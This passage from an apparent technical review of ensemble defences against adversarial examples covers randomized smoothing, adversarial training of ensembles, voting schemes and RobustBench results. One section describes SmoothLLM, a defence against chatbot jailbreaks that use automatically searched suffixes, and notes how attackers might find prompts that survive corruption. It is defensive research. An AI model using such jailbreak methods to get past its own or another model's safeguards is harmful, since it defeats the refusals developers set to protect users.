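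The 2018 ensemble has no such limit, because all four modules receive the whole picture through fixed degradations, and an attacker can change the input to each one. Whether a module's answer then changes depends entirely on its network, and there is no bound on how the network responds. Adding more modules of the same kind would not help, because the attacker could change their inputs too.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, so a builder could obtain the missing limit by adding Gaussian noise to the input of a complete degraded ensemble. Shrinking the picture by averaging 4×4 blocks of pixels would cut the noise's standard deviation to a quarter, which might help the modules recognise noisy pictures. To find out whether the degradation helps, the builder would have to compare the ensemble's certified accuracy with that of one undegraded network trained on the same noise.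 Certifying each picture would take about 100,000 runs of every module.

### SmoothLLM and corrupted prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of vote to chatbots. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce material its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks end with a string of characters found by an automated search, similar to PGD's search for a perturbation. Robey and colleagues found that changing a small share of the characters in these strings often cut their success rate by more than 90%.

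SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q percent of the characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, and a separate program classifies each answer as objectionable or acceptable. If more than half are objectionable, SmoothLLM returns one of them; otherwise it returns one of the acceptable answers.

The guarantee assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. From k and the length of the prompt, Robey and colleagues calculate the probability α that a corrupted copy is harmless. The defence then succeeds with probability

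$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and α = 0.8, the vote stops the attack with probability 99.4%. But if an attacker finds a prompt that still works after most corruptions, so that α is 0.3, the probability falls to 15%, compared with 30% for a single corrupted copy.

Without a defence, the best-known string search succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, two open language models. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used at least eight copies and replaced characters at random. It did less well against attacks that rephrase the request in ordinary language, which do not depend on exact characters. It halved their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

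The corruption also makes the chatbot worse at ordinary tasks. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues avoided most of this loss on an instruction-following test by answering the original prompt whenever the vote showed no problem. Under heavier corruption, the chatbots often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judging programs counted this reply as a successful jailbreak.

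Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. Because the vote has no useful gradient, they attacked a smooth stand-in that blended tokens instead of corrupting characters, then used the resulting attacks against SmoothLLM. These were no stronger than attacks made for an undefended model. As with *ME-Net*, this may mean that the adaptive attack did not suit the defence.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that the k-unstable assumption rarely holds in practice. As more characters change, the success rate of real attacks declines exponentially instead of dropping to zero at some k. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed, and derives new bounds from measured success rates.

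That is more realistic, but it is still an assumption about the attack. Measurements on today's attacks can't bound ε for an attacker who searches specifically for prompts that still work after corruption. Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes only a limit on the size of the perturbation, so it also covers future attacks.

### Training the ensemble on attacks against itself

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a network is robust, but it has held up under strong attacks and doesn't need thousands of runs per picture. A builder can train each network in an ensemble on attacks against that network, or train the ensemble as one model on attacks against all of it. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods on CIFAR-10.

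In the joint version, the ensemble averages its networks' probabilities. For every batch of training images, the program takes seven attack steps against this average, with a budget of 8/255. It then updates all the networks together to reduce

$$L(\bar f(x), y) + L(\bar f(\tilde x), y)$$

where f̄ is the average, x the clean image and x̃ the attacked one. The networks start from different random weights and get no other encouragement to differ. If one perturbation fools the networks jointly, training penalises exactly that failure, which diversity methods such as ADP address only indirectly.

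The table shows accuracy under 500 steps of PGD at 8/255. Grefenstette and colleagues also trained one wider network with about as many weights as two normal ones, a control that many ensemble papers leave out.

| Model | Weights | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 1× | 95% | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 2× | 95% | 2% |
| One network, adversarially trained | 1× | 84% | 44% |
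| One wider network, adversarially trained | about 2× | 85% | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 2× | – | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 2× | 87% | 52% |

Joint training gained five points over both models of similar size, and its clean accuracy was two points higher than the wider network's. Training the networks separately gave no advantage over widening one of them. Using four networks instead of two raised clean accuracy by a point but did not improve accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

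The five-point advantage may be partly an artefact of the attack. Grefenstette and colleagues also tested the ensemble of four against attacks that bypass the softmax to avoid vanishing gradients. These reduced its accuracy to 49.7%, or 48.7% when the ensemble averaged logits. They did not report results for the same attacks on the pair or the wider network, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

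The four networks were surprisingly weak on their own, with clean accuracies from 49.0% to 79.1% and accuracies under attack from 23.7% to 43.9%. Together they reached 87.6% on clean images and 49.7% under attack. The designers of degraded ensembles had hoped to combine poor modules into a good classifier in this way, but here the improvement came from joint training on undegraded images. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each network may be most confident on the images where it is robust, and so carry more weight there, but they did not test this.

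A builder could train degraded modules in the same way, applying the degradations when computing the attacks. The two controls would be the wider network and the same number of undegraded networks trained jointly.

### Combining networks that are already robust

Joint training requires all the networks to be in memory at once. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, instead combined networks that had already been trained with different versions of adversarial training. One used standard PGD training, and the other two used TRADES and MART, which have different losses. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best of the three networks scored 54.86%.

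Summing their logits lowered this to 51.9%. The TRADES and MART networks correctly classified 65.5% and 66.8% of the examples made to attack the sum, but the PGD network correctly classified only 48.8%, and its large logits pulled the total towards the wrong class. A majority vote scored 57.4%. Devvrit and colleagues reached 59.8% by choosing the best three of seven networks.

Yu and colleagues had found the opposite for networks trained in the same way: averaging their logits was usually more robust than taking a vote. Both results can hold if the scale of the logits matters, since a vote stops a network with large logits from dominating. Summing the logits of three TRADES networks did improve robustness, from 54.08% for one network to 56.4% for the three.

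Voting is also harder to attack, so its figures are more likely to be too high. Devvrit and colleagues designed new attacks for this reason. One attack finds the networks that still predict the correct class, picks the one that gives that class the lowest probability, and changes the input slightly to push that network towards an error. Yu and colleagues' attack would be a useful independent check of the 59.8% figure.

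Jung and Song (2025) used a pruned, adversarially trained ensemble to save memory and time. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) uses an ensemble of adversarially trained decision trees to detect intrusions into computer networks. Attacks on this ensemble succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 25% for adversarially trained single models and 56% for undefended ones.

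That comparison favours the ensemble, because the 25% figure covers several types of model while the ensemble uses only the type that was most robust on its own. That type scored 0.95 on the paper's robustness index, against an average of 0.80. The fair baseline is a single adversarially trained model of the same type. The study also examines transferred attacks rather than attacks designed against the ensemble itself.

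### The best robust accuracies

The highest robust accuracies now come mostly from single, very large networks. The table compares the most robust entries on the *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) with MixedNUTS, a 2024 method that combines an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one.

| Dataset and budget | Best entry, clean | Best entry, attacked | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, attacked |
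|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

All four leading entries date from 2023 or 2024. Bunzel gives a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 75.28%, for a network called MeanSparse, but the leaderboard lists 73.10%. The lower figure is safer to use because RobustBench corrects its figures after stronger attacks.

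The leading CIFAR-10 network has 94 layers and is 16 times the basic width. By a rough count, it has ten times as many weights as each network in Grefenstette and colleagues' experiment. It would be interesting to know whether several smaller networks, trained jointly with the same total compute, could match it.

Combining networks currently improves clean accuracy more than robustness. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS is almost eight points more accurate than the most robust entry on clean images and less than one point worse under attack. The gain in clean accuracy matters because, as Bunzel found, the ten most robust models trailed the best ordinary classifier on clean images by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

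A degraded ensemble can enter the leaderboard only if it is deterministic, has useful gradients and runs no search while classifying. Croce and colleagues set these rules because defences that break them often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier more robust. An ensemble that shrinks or blurs its inputs without rounding would qualify, but one that uses random transformations would not, because it isn't deterministic. A builder who follows the rules from the start can compare the ensemble directly with the networks on the leaderboard.
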